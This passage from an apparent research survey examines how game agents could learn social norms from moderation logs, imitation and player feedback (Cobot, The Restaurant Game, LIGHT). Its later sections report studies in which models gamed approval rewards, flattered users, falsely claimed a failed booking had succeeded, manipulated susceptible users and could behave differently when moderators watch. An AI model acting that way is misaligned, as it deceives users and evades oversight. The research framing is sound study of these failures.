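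Chandrasekharan and colleagues analysed 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 of Reddit's largest communities over ten months. They found three levels of norms. Macro norms apply in most of Reddit, meso norms in certain groups of communities, and micro norms in single, relatively unusual communities. A related paper, *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), identified eight macro norms from comments that counted as violations in at least 85 of the 100 communities.

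These levels matter when a developer combines records from many communities. Breaches of a site-wide norm will appear repeatedly in the combined data, but a comment that only one community forbids may appear once as removed and many times as acceptable. A model trained without labels for each example's community will probably treat the local removals as noise. The same could happen to an agent trained on the pooled records of a hundred Minecraft servers, some of which allow raiding.

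Even within one game, verdicts can vary by region. Kwak and colleagues found that Tribunal reviewers pardoned 9.7% of reports for abusive language in Western Europe and 17.1% in South Korea. They suggest a cultural explanation, but reviewers in the two regions may also have seen different kinds of cases.

Removals also reflect what moderators dislike, and players may see things differently, as they did over droning in City of Heroes.

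### What a large platform reports

The newest figures from a large gaming platform cover Xbox, Microsoft's gaming network, in 2025. According to Pure Xbox's *Xbox Reveals Safety Data For 2025* (2026), Microsoft's systems scanned 14.8 billion pieces of content and found that 2.5% broke its policies. Much of this was abuse of the platform, the largest category, rather than hostility between players. Bullying and harassment accounted for 38 million items, or about 0.26% of everything scanned.

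Players sent in 39 million reports, of which 3.7 million led to restrictions on content or accounts. Nearly half of those restrictions were for spam. Players also made 332,000 appeals against penalties, and 26% of them succeeded. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports a similar rate for online platforms in the European Union, which overturned around 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested through the platforms' own procedures. These percentages do not measure the share of all penalties that were wrong, because people who think they have a good case are more likely to appeal.

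Rates of hostile language also vary by game. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026) examined messages from viewers, not players, on the streaming site Twitch, and classed 0.7% of Minecraft messages and 4.0% of Red Dead Redemption II messages as toxic. Minecraft supplied only a tiny part of the data. The percentages from Twitch, Xbox and Warzone can't be used to rank the three by hostility because they have different denominators (messages, scanned items and players in matches).

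All three sets of figures mainly cover what people say or post. Xbox's automatic scans, for example, check content such as text, usernames and images. If someone empties a neighbour's chest in Minecraft, the neighbour's angry message may enter a moderation record even though the theft does not.

### How the records mislead

Most bad behaviour never enters moderation records. In League of Legends, either four teammates or all nine other players witness an offence, yet Kwak and colleagues found an average of only 1.8 reports per reported match. Matches that nobody reported don't appear in the records. Asking for reports seems to increase reporting. When someone used the word "report" in chat visible to both teams, the odds that opponents would report intentional feeding or similar sabotage were about 16 times as high. This may be partly because people ask for reports in the most blatant cases.

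Moderators also miss a great deal, and they miss some kinds of violations more than others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimated that Reddit's moderators removed one in twenty violating comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. They were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove politically inflammatory comments and misogynistic or vulgar ones. A program trained on these removals would learn to predict that people mind the second group much less, but the difference may only reflect which comments moderators acted on.

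Some reports are false. Blackburn and Kwak note that players of another game, Dota 2, complained that people used its reporting system to grief innocent players. In League of Legends, reporting someone as unskilled brought no punishment, so an angry teammate might choose "intentional feeding" instead. A guild of forty could also organise to file forty reports against a rival, and a system that counted reports without checking them would treat these as strong evidence. But organised complaints can be sincere. The players who petitioned to ban Twixt were objecting to a real breach of their norms, so a moderator can't tell from the number of reports alone whether a group is defending its norms or pursuing a grudge.

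Records also change when policy changes. Xbox (2026) says that in 2025 it extended its automatic moderation to 11 more harmful topics, which included hate speech, bullying and cheating, according to GamesBeat's *Xbox parsed 14.8B pieces of content, according to 2025 Transparency Report*. Recorded bullying could therefore have risen that year only because the software had started to detect it. In the Reddit estimates, the share of comments that broke the norms apparently fell from 6.25% in 2016 to 4.28% in 2020–21, although the margins of error overlap. Moderators caught twice the proportion of these comments in the later period, so the share of all comments that they correctly removed would have risen from about 0.31% to 0.43%, which would look like worse behaviour to someone who counted only removals.

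Moderation can destroy evidence or separate it from its context. Xbox tries to block harmful content before players see it, which protects them but also prevents the reactions that would show how much they minded. The Reddit researchers knew that moderators had removed each comment, but not why. The Tribunal cases were anonymous, so researchers couldn't compare a player's behavior before and after a verdict to check whether punishment worked.

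Game logs normally don't record when a player passes an unlocked chest and leaves it alone. If a log includes positions, however, a researcher can count how many players stood within reach of the chest and how many of them opened it. Ten thefts in twenty opportunities suggest a different norm from ten thefts in ten thousand. The researcher still has to guess whether the other players respected the owner or didn't notice the chest.

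### How many flagged acts are real violations

Missed violations and false alarms together can make a record much less reliable than it looks. To work out how much, one needs the base rate b (the share of all acts that are violations), the detection rate d (the share of violations that moderators flag) and the false-alarm rate f (the share of acceptable acts that they flag by mistake). The share of flagged acts that are real violations is then:

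b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The Reddit study provides realistic values for the base rate (4.28%) and the detection rate (10%), but not for the false-alarm rate. This example applies those values to 100,000 comments and assumes that moderators wrongly remove 0.5% of acceptable comments.

| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 428 | 3,852 | 4,280 |
| Acceptable comments | 479 | 95,241 | 95,720 |
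| Total | 907 | 99,093 | 100,000 |

Only 428 of the 907 removed comments (47%) are real violations. The moderators in this example judge 99.5% of acceptable comments correctly, but there are so many acceptable comments that wrongful removals outnumber correct ones. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of real violations to 82%. The share falls when violations are rarer. If only 0.25% of acts were violations, about 5% of flagged acts would be real violations at the original detection and false-alarm rates.

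The comments that moderators left up still include 3,852 violations, a rate of 3.9%, only slightly lower than the 4.28% in the original set. An agent that took every unremoved comment as acceptable would learn from nine out of ten violations as if they were good behaviour.

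## Copying what players do

The most direct way to use a log of human behaviour is to train an agent to do what the people in it did, which is called imitation learning. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the agent learns to predict a player's next action from the situation the player was in, without any check on whether that action was right. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes behaviour cloning as supervised regression from observation to action.

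Training adjusts the agent's weights, θ, to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ log π_θ(a | s)

Here s is a situation in the log, a is the action the player took in it, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability the agent assigns to that action. The sum runs over every recorded moment. The situation may include what was on the player's screen, what the character was carrying and what other players had just said. Given a new situation, the trained network outputs a probability for each available action.

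Suppose 100 players come across the same unlocked chest, and 60 of them empty it. If the agent gives emptying the chest a probability of p, the log-probabilities of the players' choices add up to 60 log p + 40 log(1 − p), which is largest when p = 0.6. Training the agent to maximise this sum therefore moves its probabilities towards the frequencies of the players' choices, given enough data.

### From probabilities to behaviour

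The agent still has to pick one action. It can sample, which means choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities. If 2% of the recorded acts are hostile, an agent that samples will commit about 20 hostile acts in every 1,000. Or the agent can always pick the most probable act. If hostile acts make up 2% of what players do in every situation, this agent will never commit one and will behave better than the players it learned from.

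But hostility is rarely spread so evenly. In the invented log below, only 2% of 10,000 acts are hostile, but players who find an unlocked chest rob it 60% of the time. This is the only situation in which a hostile act is the most common choice.

| Situation | Recorded acts | Hostile acts by players | By an agent that samples | By an agent that picks the commonest act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At an unlocked chest | 100 | 60 | about 60 | 100 |
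| Elsewhere | 9,900 | 140 | about 140 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | about 200 | 100 |

The agent that picks the most common action is only half as hostile as the players overall, but it robs every unlocked chest it finds. A developer who compared only the totals would think the agent was an improvement. The rate in each situation is what matters, and the overall average doesn't show it.

The result also depends on what counts as one decision. The table treats each visit to a chest as one decision. If the log instead records an act every second, and each visitor spends ten seconds beside the chest, the 60 thefts are 60 out of 1,000 acts. The most common act at any given second is then something other than theft, so the same agent might never rob a chest.

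An agent that always picks the most common action can also lose useful behaviour. In Pardus, players usually did something friendly even after receiving a hostile action. An agent that chose the likelier of "friendly" and "hostile" would therefore never retaliate, but it would also never place a bounty on a troublemaker. Sanctions are often rare, so an agent that never takes rare actions may follow a norm without helping to enforce it.

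*Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes two other limits of copying. A cloned agent performs no better than its demonstrator, and chance disturbances can take it into situations no demonstration covered. As a partial remedy for teams of agents, the paper has a person control one agent at a time while the others act on what they have learned so far, so that the person demonstrates what to do in situations the team actually gets into. In an online world, that would mean a person occasionally taking over the agent's character among real players.

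Developers can also combine copying with rewards. *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem* (2025), about a strategy game, first trains an agent to copy players' actions, then rewards it partly for acting so much like the demonstrations that a second network can't distinguish the two. A setting controls how heavily the agent relies on the demonstrations. The more it relies on a reward for winning instead, the less the players' norms will constrain it.

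### The Restaurant Game

Jeff Orkin, a former game programmer, and Deb Roy of the MIT Media Laboratory tried to build a character almost entirely from recordings of ordinary players. In February 2007 they released The Restaurant Game, which paired strangers anonymously as a waitress and a customer. The customer's only instruction was to have dinner, and the waitress's was to earn money. Players could type anything and could pick up, sit on or bite nearly everything in the restaurant.

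*Capturing and Generating Social Behavior with The Restaurant Game* (Orkin and Roy) gives the number of players as over 15,000, but many of these people never played with anyone. *Collective Artificial Intelligence* (Orkin, 2013) reports that 15,965 people logged in and only 6,649 found a partner and completed a game. These players left 10,027 recordings.

The restaurant lasted only as long as each game, about eleven minutes on average, and players could not see each other's usernames, so bad behaviour could not damage anyone's reputation. Even so, Orkin estimates that about 75% of players mostly behaved as people do in restaurants. The rest did things like stacking cherry cheesecakes into a staircase and climbing onto the roof. The estimate comes from annotators flagging 227 of 1,000 games as junk, so it measures the share of games rather than players. In an earlier study, ten judges compared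 300 games with real restaurants and rated 132 as typical and 117 as atypical.

The software in Orkin and Roy's (2007) study of *The Restaurant Game* learned patterns by counting. It turned each game's log into a sequence of actions and grouped objects that players treated alike, so that eating salmon and eating pie both became eating food. It then counted how often one action followed others. If customers sat down and looked at the menu in 3,000 games, and next ate something in 1,000 of them, the probability of eating at that point was about 0.33. The model combined such probabilities for actions and words to estimate how typical a whole game was. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with judges' ratings. With a suitable cut-off, it accepted 75% of the games that the judges considered typical and filtered out 73% of the atypical ones.

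Orkin and Roy wrote that the deviant players "wash away statistically" among the larger number of ordinary ones. This works for isolated oddities but can fail when each step of the misbehaviour looks normal. In one game, the waitress and customer worked together to fill the restaurant with pie and beer. A judge gave the game 2 out of 7 for typicality, but the model did not mark it as unusual, because ordering another dish is ordinary.

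The first agents replayed a recorded player's session instead of choosing each action from these counts. They switched to another recording when their partner did something unexpected or when their own next action was impossible or statistically unlikely. Orkin and Roy, in *Automatic Learning and Generation of Social Behavior from Collective Human Gameplay*, report that the agents' interactions resembled human ones over short stretches of play. They had agents play 100 games with each other and measured the proportion of three-action sequences that also appeared in a set of 3,000 human games. The agents averaged 0.60 and human players 0.55.

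The agents scored well partly because the program steered them away from unusual acts. They had not become better than people at acting as customers and waitresses. In the highest-scoring agent game, the customer asked for a salad, got a lobster, and started ordering again after eating. The waitress brought the bill and then kept ordering drinks from the bar.

Orkin later decided that automatic methods were discarding the nuance the recordings were meant to capture. Many interesting acts occurred only a few times, so these methods filtered them out, as Orkin explains in *Defense Abridged* (2013), a blog summary of the thesis. The project therefore hired seven people online, who spent 415 hours labelling events in 1,000 games at a cost of about $3,000. Their labels covered ordering and paying, as well as sitting on the table, eating the flowers, leaving without paying, stealing the cash register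 and calling the police.

Misbehaviour was now useful for teaching the agent, because the recordings included other players' reactions to it. When a human customer sat on a table, the waitress agent replied, "SIR do not sit on the table!" When the same customer picked up the cash register, it said, "a robbery!" The agent had copied players' protests along with the situations that prompted them. Deleting every game that contained a theft would also have removed the protests against it.

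Orkin discarded data from periods when most visitors to the game's download page came from sites like the forum 4chan, because players from such forums were more often malicious and drove away people who wanted to play seriously. Hand-written rules also stopped the agent from copying certain habits, such as offering one dessert after another. Recordings of those habits stayed in the collection so that the agent could still recognize them in others.

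The annotators had marked the players' lines as polite, rude, flirtatious or drunk, and a designer could set the waitress to prefer one kind. When set to "rude", it greeted a customer with "welcome to the hell hole" and later complained about the tip.

Orkin tested the final system on how well people could converse with it. Players found a line that matched what they wanted to say 29% more often with the full system than with speech recognition alone. This is useful for game design, but it doesn't measure how reliably the waitress followed restaurant norms.

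### Three rounds of learning in LIGHT

The Restaurant Game's agents learned from a finished collection of recordings. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) at Facebook instead retrained agents on the agents' own conversations with players in LIGHT, a text-based fantasy game. They attracted players with advertisements. Each player received a character, a backstory and a location, and met another character controlled by a model. The two characters took six turns each, after which the player could start another conversation or leave. When the researchers froze the data, 13,188 people had played, and the training set held 41,131 dialogues.

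The models used in the game picked each reply from a stock of existing lines, which the researchers had vetted for offensive language, instead of composing their own. The first round's models learned only from conversations between paid crowdworkers. The second round added 50,982 examples from players who had talked to the first models, and the third added another 180,010 from players who had talked to the second.

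Shuster and colleagues trained models to copy only the human side of each conversation. They assumed that an engaged player would reply well even if the model had just said something foolish, so they treated every human reply as the correct answer. When they also trained on the models' replies as a check, accuracy on conversations with players fell from 86% to 74%. This supports using human lines to predict what humans will say, but those lines could still be unkind.

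The researchers had two tools that might have screened out players who taught the model badly. One was an automatic score for role-playing, shown to players as stars. It ranked a player's line against thousands of others by how likely it was, given the character and the conversation so far. This rewarded staying in character, so a convincing threat from a bandit could score well. Dropping the lowest-scoring dialogues lowered the model's accuracy slightly, from 87.06% to 86.69%, and a stricter cut-off lowered it further. The other tool was a safety classifier, which checked what both humans and models said. Neither tool was designed specifically to identify trolls, who deliberately feed a learning system bad material.

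Retraining improved the models. In the main test, a model had to pick the player's real reply from 20 candidates, and its accuracy rose from 81.6% after the first round to 84.6% after the second and 87.6% after the third. Players were also slightly more likely to continue to another conversation. Between 68% and 75% did so, depending on the model, and adding player data raised the rate by 1.3 percentage points (±0.7).

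The two measures did not always agree, because an agent can get better at imitating players and still become less enjoyable to talk to. A larger model made fewer mistakes than a smaller one, such as contradicting itself or forgetting which character it was playing, but players were 3.2 points less likely to continue after talking to it. Crowdworkers also found it repetitive or boring more than twice as often as the smaller one.

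Neither measure shows whether the agents picked up the players' norms. Compared with the crowdworkers, players used "stab" 8.5 times as often and "kills" 4.9 times as often, but they also used "smiles" 12.9 times as often and "hug" 3.7 times as often. These counts don't distinguish stabbing a dragon from stabbing a friend. Shuster and colleagues point out that a thief in the game who announces a plan to steal your money is much less offensive than a digital assistant that does the same. A higher continuation rate could mean that people kept playing because a character was kind or because it was entertainingly nasty.

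An agent can copy friendly acts, as Cobot did with hugs in LambdaMOO, but the LIGHT results don't show how the balance between friendliness and hostility changed from round to round.

### Learning from one person, or from a thousand games

In *Virtual Institutions*, Bogdanovych, Simoff and Esteva proposed that agents in social worlds such as Second Life each learn mainly from one person. The human and the agent share a character. While the human controls it, the agent watches and builds a graph of what the human does, with a probability for each important action. The human can later type "Do:" followed by a goal, and the agent follows the most probable path through the graph to reach it. For example, someone could train an agent to take part in an auction and then let it bid alone.

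In this proposal, designers specify in advance which roles exist, who may enter each room and what obligations follow from an action, so the agent does not have to guess all the rules. When a character tries to open a door, the software checks these rules before letting the character through. Bogdanovych and colleagues argue that making the world easier to interpret may be more worthwhile than making the agent cleverer.

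This arrangement would keep an agent within the official rules but otherwise let it take on its owner's habits. The agent might learn to be considerate from a considerate trader, but it could also learn from a scammer any scam the rules did not exclude, and it would have no way to tell that the neighbours disapproved. The paper presents a design and leaves experiments for later, so it provides no evidence about how such agents would have behaved among Second Life's residents.

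Recent work learns from far more players. *NitroGen* (2026) applies behaviour cloning to 40,000 hours of gameplay video from more than 1,000 games. The dataset pairs the video with reconstructions of the players' inputs, so the model can learn to predict what a player would do with the controls from what is on the screen. Action role-playing games make up 35% of the hours, and platform games, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles, make up another 18%.

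This scale helps a model learn to play, but it may not help it much in learning norms. Many games of these kinds have nobody else in them to treat well or badly. In games that do, opening one's own chest may look the same on screen as opening a stranger's, and then the model learns the same thing from both recordings. Pooling recordings also mixes communities, as pooling moderation records does, so the model has to recognize from the screen which kind of game it is in.

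### Restraint leaves little to copy

The main weakness of imitation is that norms often require people not to do something. An event log has no entry for a player who leaves a chest alone, so there is no action for training to make more likely.

Video is better in this respect because it includes the moments when a chest was in view and the player walked past it. Behaviour cloning can then make an agent more likely to do the same. But the recording does not show why the player walked past, and inferring what the player valued is a different task from copying the behaviour. An agent that has only learned to walk past may stop doing so when it needs diamonds, because its training never connected walking past with the chest belonging to someone else.

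Orkin and Roy ran into the same difficulty. Their model correctly flagged a game in which the customer picked up a flower, grabbed the cash register and left without paying, because customers seldom do the first two things. It had trouble with games in which customers refused service and walked out without ordering, eating or paying. Human judges found these games strange because of what was missing, but every action in them was ordinary. Orkin and Roy write that the model "cannot identify gross absences".

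## Learning from players' rewards and punishments

Players who want an agent to leave their chests alone could punish it when it opens one, and the agent could learn from this through reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a number after each one (positive for a reward, negative for a punishment) and makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. It searches for a policy (a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation) with the largest expected sum of rewards over time. The numbers usually come from a game score or a formula, but for Cobot, the software character in LambdaMOO, they came from the other residents.

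### Cobot moves into the Living Room

LambdaMOO is a virtual mansion whose residents build the rooms and write "verbs", commands such as hug or comfort that one character can use on another. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes how Charles Isbell first lived there for several months as a character called HFh. He made friends, learned the largely unwritten etiquette, and sounded people out about a software agent like Cobot. The team introduced Cobot only after convincing themselves that it would not be completely unwelcome.

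Cobot arrived in September 1999 and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held between five and twenty people. At first it could answer only one or two questions about why it was there, and about three in every thousand events in the room involved someone addressing it. It also counted who used which verbs on whom. After a month the team let residents ask about these counts. The rate at which people addressed Cobot then rose to more than fifty in every thousand events, over twice the rate for the next most popular character.

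The counts also changed the behaviour they recorded. Residents began competing to rank high on Cobot's list of playmates or to be the "most hugged". One resident learned from Cobot that a friend ranked them only nineteenth, and told the friend that they couldn't play together so much any more. Some of the recorded hugs therefore came from a contest that Cobot had started, so an agent that used hug counts to measure LambdaMOO's friendliness might overestimate it.

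Cobot used the same records to imitate people. When someone hugged it, it looked up how other characters had responded to that person's hugs and did the same. Separate records for each person were important because people used some verbs differently. For example, a character who "zaps" someone shuffles across the carpet and gives them a static shock. Some residents did this as a friendly greeting and others to show extreme displeasure, so a single rule for responding to zaps would have been wrong for one group or the other.

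### Nine actions and a policy for each user

Imitation supplied Cobot with replies, but it never started anything. The team wanted it to act unprompted without annoying people, and turned to reinforcement learning. Every few minutes on average, the new version chose one of nine actions:

- staying silent
- announcing that it wanted to discuss sports
- announcing that it wanted to discuss politics
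- quoting a sentence from the sports section of the Boston Globe
- quoting a sentence from the newspaper's political section
- starting a "roll call" with a noun from the recent conversation
- starting a roll call with a verb phrase from the conversation
- commenting on the social state of the room, as in "It sure is quiet"
- introducing two people whom it had never seen interact

A roll call is a word game in LambdaMOO. For example, someone tired of hearing about Monica Lewinsky announces "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL", and everyone who feels the same joins in.

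The developers settled much of what Cobot could learn about norms in advance by choosing this list. They picked activities that were already common in LambdaMOO, and none of the nine was an attack, so at worst residents could teach Cobot to be tiresome. They also counted silence as an action, so residents could reward it.

Residents gave explicit feedback with two new verbs, "reward" and "punish". Cobot also treated some existing verbs as weaker, implicit feedback, so a hug counted as a small reward and a spank as a small punishment. Cobot applied all feedback to its most recent unprompted action. This caused errors because it also answered questions and returned hugs between those actions. If someone hugged it for a clever answer, the hug might instead reinforce a remark about baseball from two minutes earlier.

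Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was present, rather than pooling everyone's feedback into one policy. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues give three reasons for this in *Cobot*, a shorter paper on the experiment. First, people in LambdaMOO clearly had different tastes, so it made sense to take users' identities into account from the start. Second, feedback was scarce, at fewer than 700 examples a month, and a single policy that had to account for which of some 250 people were present would have taken too long to learn. Third, the team expected a few enthusiasts to supply much of the feedback and did not want them to dominate.

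Each policy could also depend on features of the situation, such as how busy the room was, how many of the user's friends were there and whether anyone had recently started a roll call. Cobot stored a weight for each combination of feature and action. A positive weight made the action more likely when the feature was present, and a negative weight made it less likely.

### What 254 teachers taught it

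Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions. Residents rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about 5%. Of the 254 people who gave feedback, 218 responded to 20 or fewer actions each, and only 15 responded to 50 or more. One resident, whom the papers call User M, responded to 594 actions. Another, User S, responded to 69.

M loved roll calls, and Cobot's policy for M came to give the two roll-call actions a combined probability of 0.99. S preferred comments on the social state of the room, and the policy for S gave them a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.11 if Cobot had chosen randomly among its nine actions. When M or S entered the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that person's preferences, and it shifted back after they left.

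Cobot learned subtler preferences from a few users. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when Cobot kept repeating them, and User P, who followed Cobot to its own room and trained it there, had different preferences in private. But for the vast majority of the 254 users, Cobot still chose its actions almost at random. They had given too little feedback for it to detect a preference, and may not have had a consistent one.

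The method of mixing came from Christian Shelton, a member of the team. Shelton (2000), in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines a television that chooses programmes for whoever is in the room, with a dial on which each person can reward it. Someone who gives rewards twice as large should not get twice the control, so Shelton gives each person present an equal total vote. In the simplest version, the probability of action a when n users are present is the plain average of their policies:

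π(a) = (π_1(a) + … + π_n(a)) / n

The following example uses the published figures for M and S, but it is an illustration and not a record of what Cobot did when they met. Suppose the two of them are alone with Cobot. M's policy leaves at most 1% for everything except roll calls, so its probability of social commentary is close to zero. With an equal say for each, the probability that Cobot comments is:

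(0.38 + 0) / 2 = 0.19

If each policy instead counted in proportion to the amount of feedback behind it, the probability would be:

(69 × 0.38 + 594 × 0) / (69 + 594) ≈ 0.04

S would hear a comment about once in 25 actions instead of once in five, and at least 88% of Cobot's actions would be roll calls. M would have gained this control just by using the verbs more often. Shelton's full method goes beyond a plain average by adjusting each person's votes in response to everyone else's, which could raise the share of social commentary above 19%.

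Giving each resident an equal say also has a drawback, because a resident who wanted quiet but rarely punished Cobot would have voted mostly for talking. With so little feedback, that resident's policy would have stayed nearly random, choosing silence only about one time in nine.

### Why the average reward fell

Average reward usually rises when reinforcement learning succeeds, but Cobot's fell over the five months even though it was learning what M and S wanted. Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that LambdaMOO's residents valued novelty, so an action that delighted them in May could irritate them by August. The second is that people stopped giving feedback when they were getting what they wanted. Both M and S gave it less often as Cobot's behaviour came to match their preferences.

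The total amount of feedback, counting both rewards and punishments, also fell, so residents were probably not just punishing Cobot more and more. They may have become bored, since people stop giving feedback when they lose interest in an agent as well as when they are satisfied with it. Better evidence of learning is that Cobot's behavior around M and S closely matched what they rewarded. But this is evidence about a few dedicated trainers, and it shows very little about the other residents of the Living Room.

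### How residents could restrain Cobot

Any resident could use a "silence" verb to stop Cobot from speaking aloud for a random length of time, without waiting for it to learn that they wanted it to stop. It could still whisper to individuals. An opt-out verb removed a person from its statistics but still let them talk to it. The developers also limited how often it acted unprompted, and it whispered its answers unless the questioner asked for them aloud.

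These measures were not always enough, because some people filled the room with noise by repeatedly querying Cobot aloud. The developers let a group of identified regulars make Cobot ignore a particular player, except to occasionally tell the player that it was doing so. Regulars could then deal with a nuisance immediately, without going through LambdaMOO's legal system. In other worlds, a similar control could keep a malicious player from training an agent.

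Even so, some residents complained that Cobot had made the room noisier, and others that it had changed how people interacted there. Neither complaint had much to do with which of the nine actions Cobot chose, so rewards and punishments could not have resolved them.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Cobot had a short menu of fairly harmless actions. A chatbot can say almost anything, which gives it many more ways to win approval.

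On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

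Good ratings helped hide GPT‑4o's flattery, much as falling reward had hidden Cobot's learning. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It is uncertain how much of the flattery came from the clicks, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, which OpenAI thought may have contributed.

In a cleaner test, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to approval. They measured approval by the heart, or "Love" reaction, that users can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, so the researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would earn a heart and used its predictions as rewards, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness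 and safety.

With real users, the version that gave approval the most weight received 28% more hearts than the version that ignored it, but its helpfulness score fell by 16% and its safety score also fell. Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have earned one. The chatbot learned to say "bye" more often, and the share of its replies that contained the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In one conversation it kept saying goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

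Han and colleagues also found that users seldom gave hearts to refusals, even justified ones, and that the model predicting hearts sometimes gave such refusals lower scores. In an online world, an agent that refuses to help a player wreck a neighbour's house would probably get few rewards, such as hugs, from that player.

Agents can also learn shortcuts for avoiding punishment. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a programming assistant that Cursor retrains on users' responses, sometimes every five hours. Training originally discarded every example in which the assistant issued an invalid command, so the assistant learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The developers noticed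 both habits and changed the rewards.

Flattery also has sources other than approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models. After the stage in which models learn to imitate example answers, they already scored at least 92% as high on tests of sycophancy as they did after the next stage, which trains them on judgments of which answers are better. This later stage increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

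*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained only to continue text already deferred to claims in a prompt, but rarely abandoned a stated answer because a user objected. All the models with further training did abandon answers for that reason. A developer who removed every thumbs-up from the training process might therefore still produce a sycophantic model. These results concern training on prepared examples and judgments, so they don't contradict Meta's finding that training on live users' approval can make a model worse.

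### Manipulation learned from user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn worse ways to win approval than flattery. The researchers started with a small language model that had already received safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the new version then talked to more simulated users.

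In one scenario, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. Within a few rounds, the model was learning to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. An agent in Minecraft could face the same incentive if a player asked it to guard a house and rewarded it for a good report without first checking the house.

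In another scenario, users described a temptation such as drug abuse, and some gave good ratings to replies that encouraged it. Williams and colleagues reduced the share of these susceptible users to 2%. The model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else suitable advice. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model scored no worse than before training.

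Cobot also behaved differently depending on who was present, and its developers reasonably counted this as a success. Adapting to individuals keeps an agent from imposing one user's tastes on everybody, but it can also lead the agent to behave badly only around people who reward it for doing so. A moderator checking on such an agent might not see the bad behaviour, because the agent could act differently around moderators.

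The attempted remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour little but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the model from lying about whether a booking had succeeded, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

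The main weakness of these experiments is that they used simulated users, and the researchers concede that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. The results show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would do so with real people. Meta's chatbot, which learned from real people's reactions, developed a milder fault, though its training also included rewards for safety and helpfulness.

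In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a similar pattern when they trained models to compete for simulated audiences. In a sales task, the training raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. On simulated social media, it raised engagement by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, even though they had told the models to remain truthful.

### Pleasing an audience and following its norms

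A reward may reflect only one person's taste. M's rewards showed that M enjoyed roll calls, but not that LambdaMOO's residents expected roll calls of one another or would have disapproved of someone who never started one.

Taste and norms can also conflict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models said that 51% of them were not at fault.

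The researchers then had people read or take part in conversations about such quarrels. Participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality than non-flattering ones and were more willing to use the flattering model again. They also became less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Training a model on ratings from people like these would probably move it further from the community's verdicts. Those verdicts are only one community's view, and the researchers note that their human responses probably reflect American norms. Still, the verdicts are much closer to a norm than the poster's own opinion is.

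One reason for the gap is that the other party to the quarrel isn't in the conversation, so they can't rate the answer. The flattering model also mentioned that person less often. Another reason is that upholding a norm sometimes means displeasing the person who gives the rewards. In Orkin's restaurant, the waitress agent told a customer to get off the table, and a customer with a "punish" button would probably have pressed it.

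Approval is a better guide when the person giving it is also affected by what the agent does. Cursor trained another of its models, which suggests code as programmers type, on whether they accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The model had learned some restraint because the programmers who judged its suggestions were also interrupted by the bad ones.

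When an agent takes diamonds from a neighbour's unlocked chest and gives them to another player, the recipient benefits and the neighbour loses. The recipient may reward the agent with a hug at once. Under Cobot's rules, if the neighbour punished the agent hours later, the punishment would count mainly against the agent's most recent action, which might have been an unrelated greeting.

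## Working out the rules from behaviour and sanctions

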